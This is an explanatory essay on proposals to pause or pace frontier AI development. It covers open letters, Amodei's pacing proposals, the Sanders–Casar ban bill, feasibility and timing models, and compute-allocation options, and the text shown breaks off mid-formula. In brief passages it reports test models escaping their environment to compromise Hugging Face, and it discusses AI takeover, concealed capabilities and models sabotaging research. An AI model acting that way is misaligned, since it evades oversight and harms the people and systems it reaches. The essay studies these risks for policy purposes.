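# The politics and timing of proposals to pause or slow frontier AI

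## What is being proposed, and what would make it feasible?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, mostly in the United States, do this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, campaigners, researchers and legislators have proposed slowing it down, and in 2026 the heads of some of these companies joined them. Supporters mostly argue that developers' ability to build powerful models is growing faster than their ability to control them, and that extra time would let safety research and law catch up. Opponents reply that a slowdown would give an advantage to China or to less careful companies, delay AI's benefits, or break down.

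Proposals for a "slowdown" have little in common beyond that aim. Some people want to pause the training of larger models for a few months. Others want waiting periods between models, and two members of Congress want to permanently outlaw a whole class of future systems.

### Where a slowdown could act

A frontier model begins as a neural network, an enormous set of adjustable numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs text, code and images through the network on many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the network predicts the data better. Much of the training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The resulting model can answer questions, write software or work through a long task on its own. The developer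 tests it, uses it internally, and then deploys it, or releases it to customers.

All of this takes compute, the field's word for chips, data centers and the electricity that runs them. Developers measure the compute behind a model in total operations, which is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and the number of seconds they run. A company can calculate this total before a training run begins, which is much of its appeal to anyone drafting a rule.

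A government could limit hardware or forbid training runs above a certain size. Both are blunt measures, because compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, would rather base thresholds on capability, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Regulators would block the training or deployment of a model that crossed a threshold unless its safety had improved to match. He gives no values for the thresholds. Since nobody can measure the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet, a rule of this kind has to rely on forecasts or on tests partway through the run.

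A rule on public release would come too late to prevent harm that models cause during testing, though release is the obvious place for a rule because drug regulators also step in before a product reaches the public. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

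AI companies now use their newest models to write code and run experiments for the next ones. This loop, in which each generation speeds up the next, is called recursive self-improvement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly for this reason. According to Diario TI, he proposes that companies initially wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance their next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

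### From a six-month letter to a bill in Congress

The first proposal to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, dated it March 22, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit.

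Fortune (2023) reported over 1,100 signatories when the letter was released, and the total later reached 31,810. The request was narrower than much of the commentary suggested. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that existing products and most AI research could continue, and that only a very small pool of developers could train the models covered by the pause. The letter gives no numerical threshold for "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. The institute suggested total training compute as a proxy. It also conceded that the governance reforms it wanted, such as new regulators and a system of audits, would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

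The letter drew attention, but no leading developer announced a pause in response and no government ordered one. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no request to slow down, which may be why they could sign it.

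Later that year the Center for Effective Altruism, a charity, hosted a debate on pausing among people who all considered AI dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the organizers could not find one participant willing to defend the six-month version. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months of preparation before their next big training run, so the pause might have stopped nothing. And when it ended, everybody would be more or less where they had started. Participants who still favored a pause wanted a different ending for it:

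- Some wanted to wait until dangerous AI was close, and then stop for about as long as the leading developers' head start over their rivals allowed.
- David Manheim wanted to stop until a regulator existed that could inspect frontier models, somewhat as the US Food and Drug Administration inspects drugs.
- Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which might last decades.

Others opposed a pause altogether. Nora Belrose predicted that it would push work into countries that had not joined, and that the question of when to lift it would turn into a culture war. Amodei, looking back in 2026, took a middle position. He said the idea "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

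The Future of Life Institute released the next big statement, its *Statement on Superintelligence*, on October 22, 2025, this time with no time limit. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

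The mix of signatories was unusual enough to make news. It ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, to Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The total number of signatures is unclear. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported almost 65,000 by the end of the month. The institute's own counters have since shown different totals, with 71,390 on the statement's site and 134,015 on the institute's page of open letters.

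A company could have complied with the 2023 letter by postponing one training run. Complying with the 2025 statement would mean giving up the goal of superintelligence, though ordinary model development could continue below that threshold as long as someone could tell where it was. The statement's conditions for going ahead are scientific agreement and public buy-in, but it doesn't say who would judge whether they had been met. One signatory, the AI researcher Stuart Russell, said in the press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures first. That is a fair description of the wording, but the proposal would work as a ban if the conditions were never met.

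In 2026, calls to pause or slow frontier AI also came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies published a letter, and in September Amodei argued for slower progress in his first essay. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed going much further than either executive. On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined his own proposed law but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

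### Pause, pacing, conditional pause, ban

People who say they want to "slow AI" may disagree on the main practical questions of what should stop, who should decide, and what would allow it to resume.

| | What stops | Who decides | What ends it | A real proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training above a threshold | The companies together, or a government | A date, or the completion of some task | The 2023 letter from the Future of Life Institute: six months for anything above GPT-4 |
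| Pacing | Nothing outright; each advance in capability has to wait | The companies at first, then a regulator | The wait runs out, or safety work catches up | The 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants before a new model helps build its successor |
| Conditional pause | Nothing, until a stated condition comes true | Whoever judges the condition, often the company itself | The condition no longer holds | Anthropic's stated readiness to stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely |
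| Permanent ban | Development and deployment of a whole class of systems | A legislature | Repeal | The ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar introduced |

Real proposals often fit more than one of these categories. Sanders and Casar combine their ban with a pause on advanced AI development, which would last until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in operation. The 2025 statement falls somewhere between a pause and a ban. Amodei proposes pacing, but he would also let regulators block a particular model that posed an unacceptable risk.

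The conditional pause is the easiest of these proposals to promise and the hardest for an outsider to check. Amodei writes in a parenthesis in his second essay that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", which leaves Anthropic to judge its own belief. Sanders's office has collected similar statements from major AI companies, which said they would halt or pause if their technology became hard to operate safely or outpaced their safeguards. MeriTalk reports that, in the office's view, none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to act on them. Sanders is an interested party, but the gap is real. A company commits to very little if it sets no numerical threshold for pausing and has no outside judge. It would commit to much more by fixing danger thresholds in advance and letting an outside evaluator decide whether they have been reached.

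### Four tests of feasibility

Arguments about whether a slowdown is "realistic" tend to go unresolved because the word covers several questions. *The Feasibility of a Pause*, an argument for a pause by the campaign group PauseAI, separates political feasibility from technical enforceability. It helps to divide the question further, into four tests.

The feasibility of a slowdown depends partly on whether whoever orders it has the legal authority to do so. A company can delay its own model, and Congress can regulate a national industry, but rival companies have a weaker legal basis for agreeing among themselves to slow down. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

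A proposal is feasible only if enough of the people whose consent it needs will vote for it or sign it. A federal bill needs a majority in the House of Representatives, in practice 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, and then the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. An agreement among companies needs every developer near the frontier to sign, and a treaty needs governments to join. The total number of signatures matters little if the necessary ones are missing. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause drew tens of thousands of signatures, but not those of the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

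Enforcing a pause or slowdown requires detecting violations and penalizing them. PauseAI argues that governments could track chips much as they track nuclear material, because only ASML makes the lithography machines that the best chips require, only TSMC can manufacture those chips, and only Nvidia designs the most advanced ones. The last claim is too strong, since Google trains frontier models on chips of its own design, but the supply chain does depend on very few companies. Training methods grow more efficient every year, as *Pause For Thought* points out, so a fixed limit on compute permits more capable models each year it stands. Amodei relies instead on embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with the kind of access an employee has. They could see things that a count of chips would miss, but only at companies that let them in voluntarily or are required to by law.

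To be **durable**, a slowdown would have to survive commercial pressure, a change of mind or a change of government. Matthew Barnett raised the opposite worry in the 2023 debate, that an AI pause might be hard to end. He pointed to supposedly temporary moratoria that became permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests.

A proposal can do well on one test and badly on another. The most concrete slowdown any company had announced by the end of November 2026 was Anthropic's decision to put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay easily passes the first two tests because it needed no law and no one else's consent. It does poorly on enforceability, because no outsider could have compelled it or can extend it, and worse on durability, because Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments,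 according to Diario TI. The Sanders–Casar bill has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It carries prison terms of up to 20 years but faces "long odds" in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

### The US political calendar

Any proposal that needs a federal law must also fit a fixed timetable. Each Congress lasts two years. Voters elect the entire House and about a third of the Senate every second November, and the new members take their seats on January 3. The 119th Congress, with Republicans in control of both chambers, runs until January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but the bill gets a new number, must gather cosponsors again, and starts over in committee.

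The 120th Congress then sits until January 3, 2029. Democrats, who won both chambers on November 3, 2026, will control them, and Donald Trump will remain president throughout, since his term ends on January 20, 2029. The next presidential election is on November 7, 2028, when the whole House is also up for election. A bill that Trump would refuse to sign would therefore need either a two-thirds majority in each chamber while he is in office or a different president afterward. Possible candidates have already started to position themselves. The Los Angeles Times described several of them hurrying out AI proposals in September 2026.

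This calendar is slow compared with the pace that worries Amodei. He wrote in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He may well be wrong about the date, which reflects a fear rather than a measurement. If he is right, the danger will arrive between March and September 2027, when the new Congress will be at most nine months old and the presidential election still more than a year away. "Unfortunately, passing laws can take time," he wrote, as quoted by The Indian Express, and he wants the companies to agree on their own standards in the meantime.

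## Should a pause come now or later?

Many people who would support a pause want it to start later, when AI is closer to being dangerous. Waiting is risky if passing laws takes as long as Amodei expects, because the law or agreement has to be ready when the pause needs to start. But there is a serious argument for waiting, which assumes that any pause will be short.

### The case for waiting

Some participants in the 2023 debate wanted to stop only once dangerous AI was close, which Scott Alexander calls a "surgical pause" in *Pause For Thought*. The argument is that if developers are going to stop for six months, they should pick the six months that help most. A pause would mainly provide time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. That research goes better with stronger models to experiment on, because a weak model may lack the abilities that researchers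 need to learn to control.

How long a pause can last depends on the leader's lead, which is the time followers would need to reach its present capability. In Alexander's example, the West is on the verge of dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West could stop for slightly less than two years and still finish first. A single company could do the same, which people in the field call burning a lead. But a leader can burn a given lead only once. If it stops while AI is still fairly harmless, its rivals catch up, and everyone reaches the dangerous stage together, with no lead left for another pause.

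An early pause could also reduce support for a later one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The first is that the pause comes too early, people conclude that it was pointless, and they are less willing to pause again when it would help.

As *Pause For Thought* acknowledges, the surgical pause has an obvious weakness, because people may not know that dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is. Supporters suggest being very conservative about both, which in practice means pausing earlier and for less time than would be ideal.

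The research argument for waiting also depends on the year. Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that theorizing about AI before there were interesting systems to study had led the field into dead ends. But the few alignment researchers Alexander had asked said they still had enough work to do on GPT-4. The argument has lost some of its force since then, because models that can break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, give researchers plenty to study. They would learn even more from the next generation, but that will be true of every generation, so it doesn't help decide when to stop waiting.

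### Katja Grace's case for pausing as soon as possible

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, made the opposite case in 2026, in response to people who want a pause at some point but not yet. Her argument is short, and she claims only that her premises are at least as likely as theirs. Readers did much of the testing of her argument in their replies.

Grace's first point is that stopping the industry takes time, and AI keeps advancing in the meantime. One reader disagreed, pointing to recent US government controls on a new Anthropic model. This reader thought the government could get about 80 percent of the way to a pause by telling the big American developers to stop and working out the details later. Others replied that the controls covered release, and a company that can't release a model can still develop the next one. A treaty would take much longer. Another reader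 thought the likely steps were to build support, write workable proposals, negotiate, negotiate again when the first round fails, and then sign something that takes effect two years later. So Grace's premise holds up well for an international pause and less well for an emergency order to a few American companies. Even the reader who thought such an order could come quickly wanted people to start building the political will for it now.

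She also expects a first pause to make a second one easier. Many people withhold support because they think a pause is impossible. A successful pause would prove them wrong, and the arrangements made for it would still be in place for the next one.

COVID-19 is the obvious counterexample to the idea that an early pause would be useful practice. One reader doubted that the restrictions of 2020 had left the public any readier for another pandemic, since support for them fell and their opponents have had years to organize. Other readers found the comparison weak, because lockdowns disrupted everyone's daily life, whereas most people would barely notice if a few companies stopped training larger models. Governments also learned from the pandemic how to get vaccines developed and produced very fast. The reader who had raised COVID settled on the more careful claim that practice helps if people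 agree afterward that the measure worked and was worth it. That seems right, but an early AI pause would have trouble meeting this condition, because success would mean that something did not happen.

Another reader thought an early pause was about equally likely to raise or lower the chance of a later one. The reader worried that pausing while risk was low could let China catch up, or let powerful opponents say, correctly, that the pause had made nobody much safer. This estimate is one person's guess, and there is no track record of AI pauses to check it against.

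Grace's next premise is that the public already dislikes AI but feels powerless because it believes technological progress is unstoppable. She thinks more people would act if they saw institutions change the course of a technology. A skeptical reader noted that AI apps have topped the app-store charts for years, but this is weak evidence against her, since people use many products they would like the government to restrain. The reader's stronger objection is that a pause would change politics, but for the worse, because an agency that exists to hold back a technology has no incentive ever to let it go ahead. The reader thought this had happened to nuclear power.

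Her best premise is that people will recognize the danger late. Some models already seem somewhat dangerous, nobody can tell how dangerous the new ones are, and they are improving very fast. Anyone who plans to stop at the last safe moment has to predict from today's model what the next one will do. Several readers expected warnings, and one thought a stream of minor ones had already begun. But warnings help only if they arrive before the disaster and governments act on them, and an AI capable of taking over would have a reason to hide that ability until it was sure of success. Campaigning for a pause may also get harder once AI can flood the internet with persuasive articles against one.

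The replies showed that the argument left "pause now" undefined. It could mean a cap on the size of training runs, a moratorium on data centers in one country, or a worldwide halt, and each would have different downsides. One reader thought this ambiguity meant that Grace had failed to engage with thoughtful opponents. Another read her as asking a simpler question, which was whether people who would support a particular kind of pause later have a good reason not to do it now.

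A company or country that pauses alone uses up its lead over competitors, which is a good reason to save the pause for later. People who say that a pause can last only a few months usually have this case in mind. An international pause that bound every serious developer would not use up anyone's lead, so this reason to wait mostly disappears.

### Bostrom's model of optimal timing

A pause would also delay any benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom tries to estimate how long a delay would be justified, counting only the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence could cure disease and reverse aging, then people whom an earlier launch might have saved would die during each month of delay. He compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering risky surgery. Waiting for a better surgeon may be sensible, but the patient could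 die first.

His simple model has four variables:

- m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence arrives. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 percent, because the average person has about 40 years left.
- m₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch. He sets it at 1/1,400, roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which would give a life expectancy of 1,400 years.
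- p₀ is the chance that launching today would kill everyone.
- g is the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

After a wait of t years, the risk at launch has fallen to p(t) = p₀(1 − g)^t. The expected number of life-years for someone alive today is then:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

The first term counts the years before launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. With r = −ln(1 − g), the wait that makes the total largest is:

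t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If this comes out negative, the best choice is to launch immediately.

Suppose that a launch today would have a 50 percent chance of killing everyone, and that safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. Launching immediately gives 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 expected years of life. By the formula, the best launch date is about 9.4 years away, when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. Another year of safety work would then lower the risk by roughly 2 percentage points. But a person would have a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing a launch that had an 81 percent chance of succeeding. That loss is also about 2 percentage points (0.025 × 0.81), so waiting longer gains nothing. The 9.4-year delay raises average life expectancy from 700 years to about 910, although about a fifth of people alive today die before the launch.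 If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best delay is only 8 months.

Faster safety progress doesn't always justify a longer wait. With the same 50 percent starting risk, the best delay is 1.7 years if safety work removes 90 percent of the risk each year, because most of the risk is soon gone. If safety work removes only 1 percent a year, the best delay is zero, because waiting reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile.

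So far the model gives a launch date but does not distinguish a pause now from a pause later. Bostrom therefore builds a multiphase version in which the speed of safety progress changes. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors until developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the cognitive work people do. Researchers can then examine the AGI system itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He calls this benefit the "safety windfall". He assumes that safety progress is then very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about a year, roughly at its pre-AGI rate for several years, and very slow for a long period after that.

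A hypothetical example shows why this favors a later pause. If safety work removes 10 percent of the risk in a year before AGI but 50 percent in the first year after it, a year's pause beforehand lowers a 50 percent risk to 45 percent, while a year's pause just after AGI lowers it to 25 percent. Bostrom summarizes his view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In most of his scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of months or a few years after AGI exists and before wide deployment. In some, he would even speed up the approach to AGI to reach the benefits sooner.

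This result assumes the windfall, for which Bostrom gives plausible reasons but no measurements. He also places all the AI risk at the moment of launch, but an AGI system that escaped during testing would do its harm in the period he wants to set aside for safety work. He acknowledges that there may be no single launch, only a series of advances and deployments.

A further version replaces the fixed launch date with a rule based on test results. Developers start out not knowing how risky their system is, and they test it each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. The more consistently it passes, the sooner they launch. In Bostrom's calculations this does better than any fixed delay, as long as the people in charge are willing to delay the launch after a bad result.

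The largest omission in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is future generations. In a preface to the forum version, Bostrom explains that he had planned to analyze timing from the standpoint of humanity's long-term survival as well, but left that out to keep the length down. One critic on the forum predicted that people would quote the calculation in favor of acceleration even though it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the paper's moral standpoint as the correct one, only as a possible part of a more complicated view. The critic had a point, since Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

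The model also leaves out politics. It assumes that someone can choose the launch date, and Bostrom stresses that nobody can. It omits most of the fourteen ways he lists that a pause could backfire, such as work moving to less careful developers or a short moratorium becoming permanent.

### When restraint stops being worth its costs

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts that delay has downsides and still favors a longer one. By his test, each additional year of delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the risk from AI by more than the other risks people run during that year.

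Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's 2.5 percent annual death rate is a significant overestimate. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year, which is 0.75 percent. Carlsmith hasn't fully traced the difference, but it probably arises because Bostrom's constant rate spreads deaths evenly over time, while most deaths come late in life. The average person may well have 40 years left, yet relatively few of the people alive today will die in the next few years. For delays of that length, 0.75 percent is the better number, and it also matches the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites.

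Carlsmith also gives a lot of weight to future generations and thinks ignoring them would be a glaring moral omission. For them, a year's delay matters because some other catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, might end civilization in the meantime. He puts the chance of that at about 0.1 percent a year. To be worthwhile, a year's delay therefore has to cut the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how one weighs people alive today against future generations. He expects that to be quite easy, "maybe not for decades, but at least for years".

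The simple model's answer changes a great deal with these figures. The table keeps the assumption that safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. Its last row applies the same reasoning to humanity's survival and ignores individual deaths.

| What a year of delay costs | Best delay if the starting risk is 50% | Best delay if the starting risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% chance of dying (Bostrom) | 9.4 years | 8 months |
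| 0.75% chance of dying (Carlsmith) | 20 years | 11 years |
| 0.1% chance of another existential catastrophe (Carlsmith) | 38 years | 29 years |

The longest delays shouldn't be taken literally, because they require safety research to keep up the same pace for decades and the slowdown to hold throughout. Carlsmith doubts that a slowdown could last that long. He cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. He thinks a large coalition of countries could maintain the slowdown for at least a few years, and that those would be the most valuable years for research anyway.

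Even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the best level of risk to accept isn't zero. Binder (2021), who modeled the problem earlier in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Carlsmith similarly criticizes some advocates of restraint for wanting to keep AI on hold over a risk of 1 percent or less, or until there is something like a formal proof of safety, without asking how fast the risk is falling.

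Restraint can stop being worth it sooner in the real world than in an idealized one. Carlsmith worries most about international schemes that put AI development under a single project or a dominant country, and about democracies losing ground to authoritarian governments. A badly run slowdown could also cause a backlash without making anyone safer. He therefore accepts that a particular pause may not be worth it even while AI still poses a significant risk.

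He prefers to think in terms of safety standards that apply at every new level of capability, rather than one big pause. Developers would need a realistic way to meet each standard and move on. On that view, the thing to do now is to create the means of slowing development, and evidence of danger determines how much to slow it.

### A capability level as the starting signal

Pausing later requires deciding how much danger is enough to justify a pause. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposes a milestone called Automated Coder, which AI reaches when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up using AI. The group is confident that aggressive pacing would be good from roughly that point on. Its members' median estimates for the milestone range from 2027 to 2030, so by the earliest estimate, the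 time for a later pause may come next year.

The reason to wait until a late stage is that AI would by then be doing much of the work of improving AI. In an illustrative scenario from the AI Futures Project, development at full speed takes a year and a half to get from the Automated Coder milestone to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. Extra months in that period would be worth more than extra months now, partly because the AI systems available would be more useful for safety research. Slowing down today would mostly delay the milestone and would do less to lengthen the dangerous period after it.

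Members of the AI Futures Project are nevertheless divided about starting aggressively today. Some think it would clearly be good, and others call it neutral or weakly good. They all want to try a moderate version immediately, so that governments and companies learn how to do it. Like Grace, they expect early pacing to set a precedent. They also worry that a plan to wait for Automated Coder would never go into effect, because the government might change its mind, or because AI might pass more dangerous milestones before everyone agreed that it had passed this one. The second worry is serious because no company will fire all its engineers to test whether AI can replace them, so outsiders would have to infer the answer from whatever the companies chose to show them.

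The main drawback of starting a pause early would be a smaller American lead over China. The AI Futures Project considers even that uncertain, because companies that race ahead with poor security may be building models for China to steal.

### Facts and values

David Manheim concluded from the 2023 debate that the vast majority of the differences were about predictions rather than values, according to *Pause For Thought*. The argument about timing is also mostly about predictions, including whether a clear warning will come before a catastrophe, whether an early pause would provoke a backlash or make the next one easier, and how large any safety windfall would be. A modest trial of pacing would provide some evidence about backlash and whether institutions learn from practice. No comparable trial exists for warning time, because the first clear warning could be the catastrophe itself.

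How much weight to give delayed benefits depends partly on values. Replacing the table's 2.5 percent death rate with 0.75 percent is a factual correction, but moving to the last row is a moral choice, because it puts the interests of everyone who might live later above those of the people who would die waiting. Bostrom points out that even among people alive today, the old and sick have more to gain from an early launch than the young and healthy, so giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay.

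How much the moral question matters depends on the level of risk. With a starting risk of 50 percent and the same 10 percent yearly progress, every row of the table supports a delay of at least nine years, so people with very different values should be able to agree on a delay of one or two years. With a starting risk of 5 percent, both rows that count only the deaths of living people favor launching immediately, while the row for humanity's survival favors waiting about 16 years.

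## What would the extra time be used for?

The delay calculations in the previous section all assumed that safety work removes some share of the remaining risk each year, but a pause doesn't guarantee that anyone will do this work. If companies stopped training stronger models and spent a year selling access to the ones they had, they might end the year knowing little more about how to control the next model. So the value of a slowdown depends on how much safety research people do during it and how much that research reduces the risk.

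### Amodei's year or two

Amodei dismissed the pause proposed in 2023 because he saw no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" Slowing down to study the alignment of the weak models of the time seemed to him like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Researchers can examine real failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and test whether a proposed fix prevents them.

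Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, provided that companies use the time to advance alignment. According to the Indian Express, he wants them to work on four things: alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), testing and evaluation, and "operational excellence", which roughly means making fewer mistakes in training, testing and securing models. He also wants the public to have more time to debate how society should use AI.

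Some of this work is easier to schedule than the rest. A company whose test environment lets models reach the internet can probably block that access within months, using methods security engineers already know. But nobody knows how long it would take to identify a model's goals by examining its internal workings.

There is some evidence that current models can do safety research, in addition to being its subjects. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, describes a project in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers worked on an open problem in AI safety for similar amounts of time, five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent. A comparison with two people on one problem is weak evidence about the field as a whole, especially about questions whose answers nobody can score.

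Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project doubts that a year or two would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the research. That would probably require an agreement with China, because the American lead is nowhere near that long. Part of his disagreement with Amodei is about how much risk is acceptable. Cutting a 40 percent risk to 10 percent would be a large reduction, but it would still fall far short of the high confidence Lifland wants. But Amodei also wrote in November that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and on that point the two do disagree. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never explains why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely.

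Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which produces a wide range of results. Amodei's proposed waiting period would therefore not add a year or two on its own.

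### Where the compute would go

Frontier companies divide their compute among developing stronger models, safety research, and inference (running finished models, mostly for customers). A slowdown takes compute away from development, and somebody has to decide where it goes instead. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four options for the US government.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company keeps for internal use. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. Companies would still earn revenue, and auditors would have only one thing to check, but no compute would be left for safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to set some aside, but expects regulators to have trouble telling safety research from capability research. It sees the pause as a stopgap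 until something better is ready.

Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for developing stronger models. Companies would have to publish the code and results from their safety share, so auditors wouldn't need to judge what counts as safety. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, making the research less relevant to their real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, allow some redactions, and raise the minimum once the rules seemed to work.

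The government could instead bar companies from using a model for AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This rule would have the largest effect if recursive self-improvement turned out to be fast, and little effect if it didn't. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The rule wouldn't move any compute to safety research, but regulators could combine it with a safety minimum.

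The most ambitious option is to cap risk directly. Embedded evaluators would estimate the existential risk from each company's work over the coming period, and the government would set a maximum, for example 1 percent per company per month. Companies could choose how to stay under it, perhaps by using a less efficient but safer design. The AI Futures Project admits that 1 percent a month is an enormous risk. By comparison, the US aviation regulator limits the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour.

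In August the group called the risk cap its best guess at the ideal system. By December Lifland preferred limits on the compute that companies use for AI research, and he wanted to pause that research as soon as possible. He wrote that contested judgments about whether to block a model seem unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. A monthly risk cap would require such judgments all the time.

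IFP's plan begins by specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a danger threshold would then get incentives to move compute and staff to either safety or diffusion. Safety includes society's resilience to threats such as cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Diffusion means getting existing AI into wider use and building new applications for it. IFP does not argue that present conditions justify the shift. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to write guidelines in advance, including plans for keeping the companies commercially viable.

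Including diffusion makes the plan more attractive to companies and to people worried about losing AI's benefits. But a company could then use all the freed compute to serve customers, which would delay the danger without doing much to make the next model safer.

### How much protection research buys

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to work out how productive safety research would have to be. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both that the danger will stay below a ceiling in every month and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. The one-year limit represents the American lead, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies halted.

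The parameters in this working paper are assumed. Gan takes his main numbers from an AI Futures Project scenario in which 18 months at full speed after the Automated Coder milestone have a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover. He calls these figures judgments rather than estimates. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output.

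At full speed, the company in the model spends 50 percent of its compute on capability research, 45 percent on customers and 5 percent on safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which makes the current model and all later ones less dangerous. Gan separates two kinds of danger:

- **State hazard** is the danger of having a model of a given strength in operation. It builds up for as long as the model is there.
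- **Step hazard** is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far the company advances and not on how long it takes.

The total hazard per month is:

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

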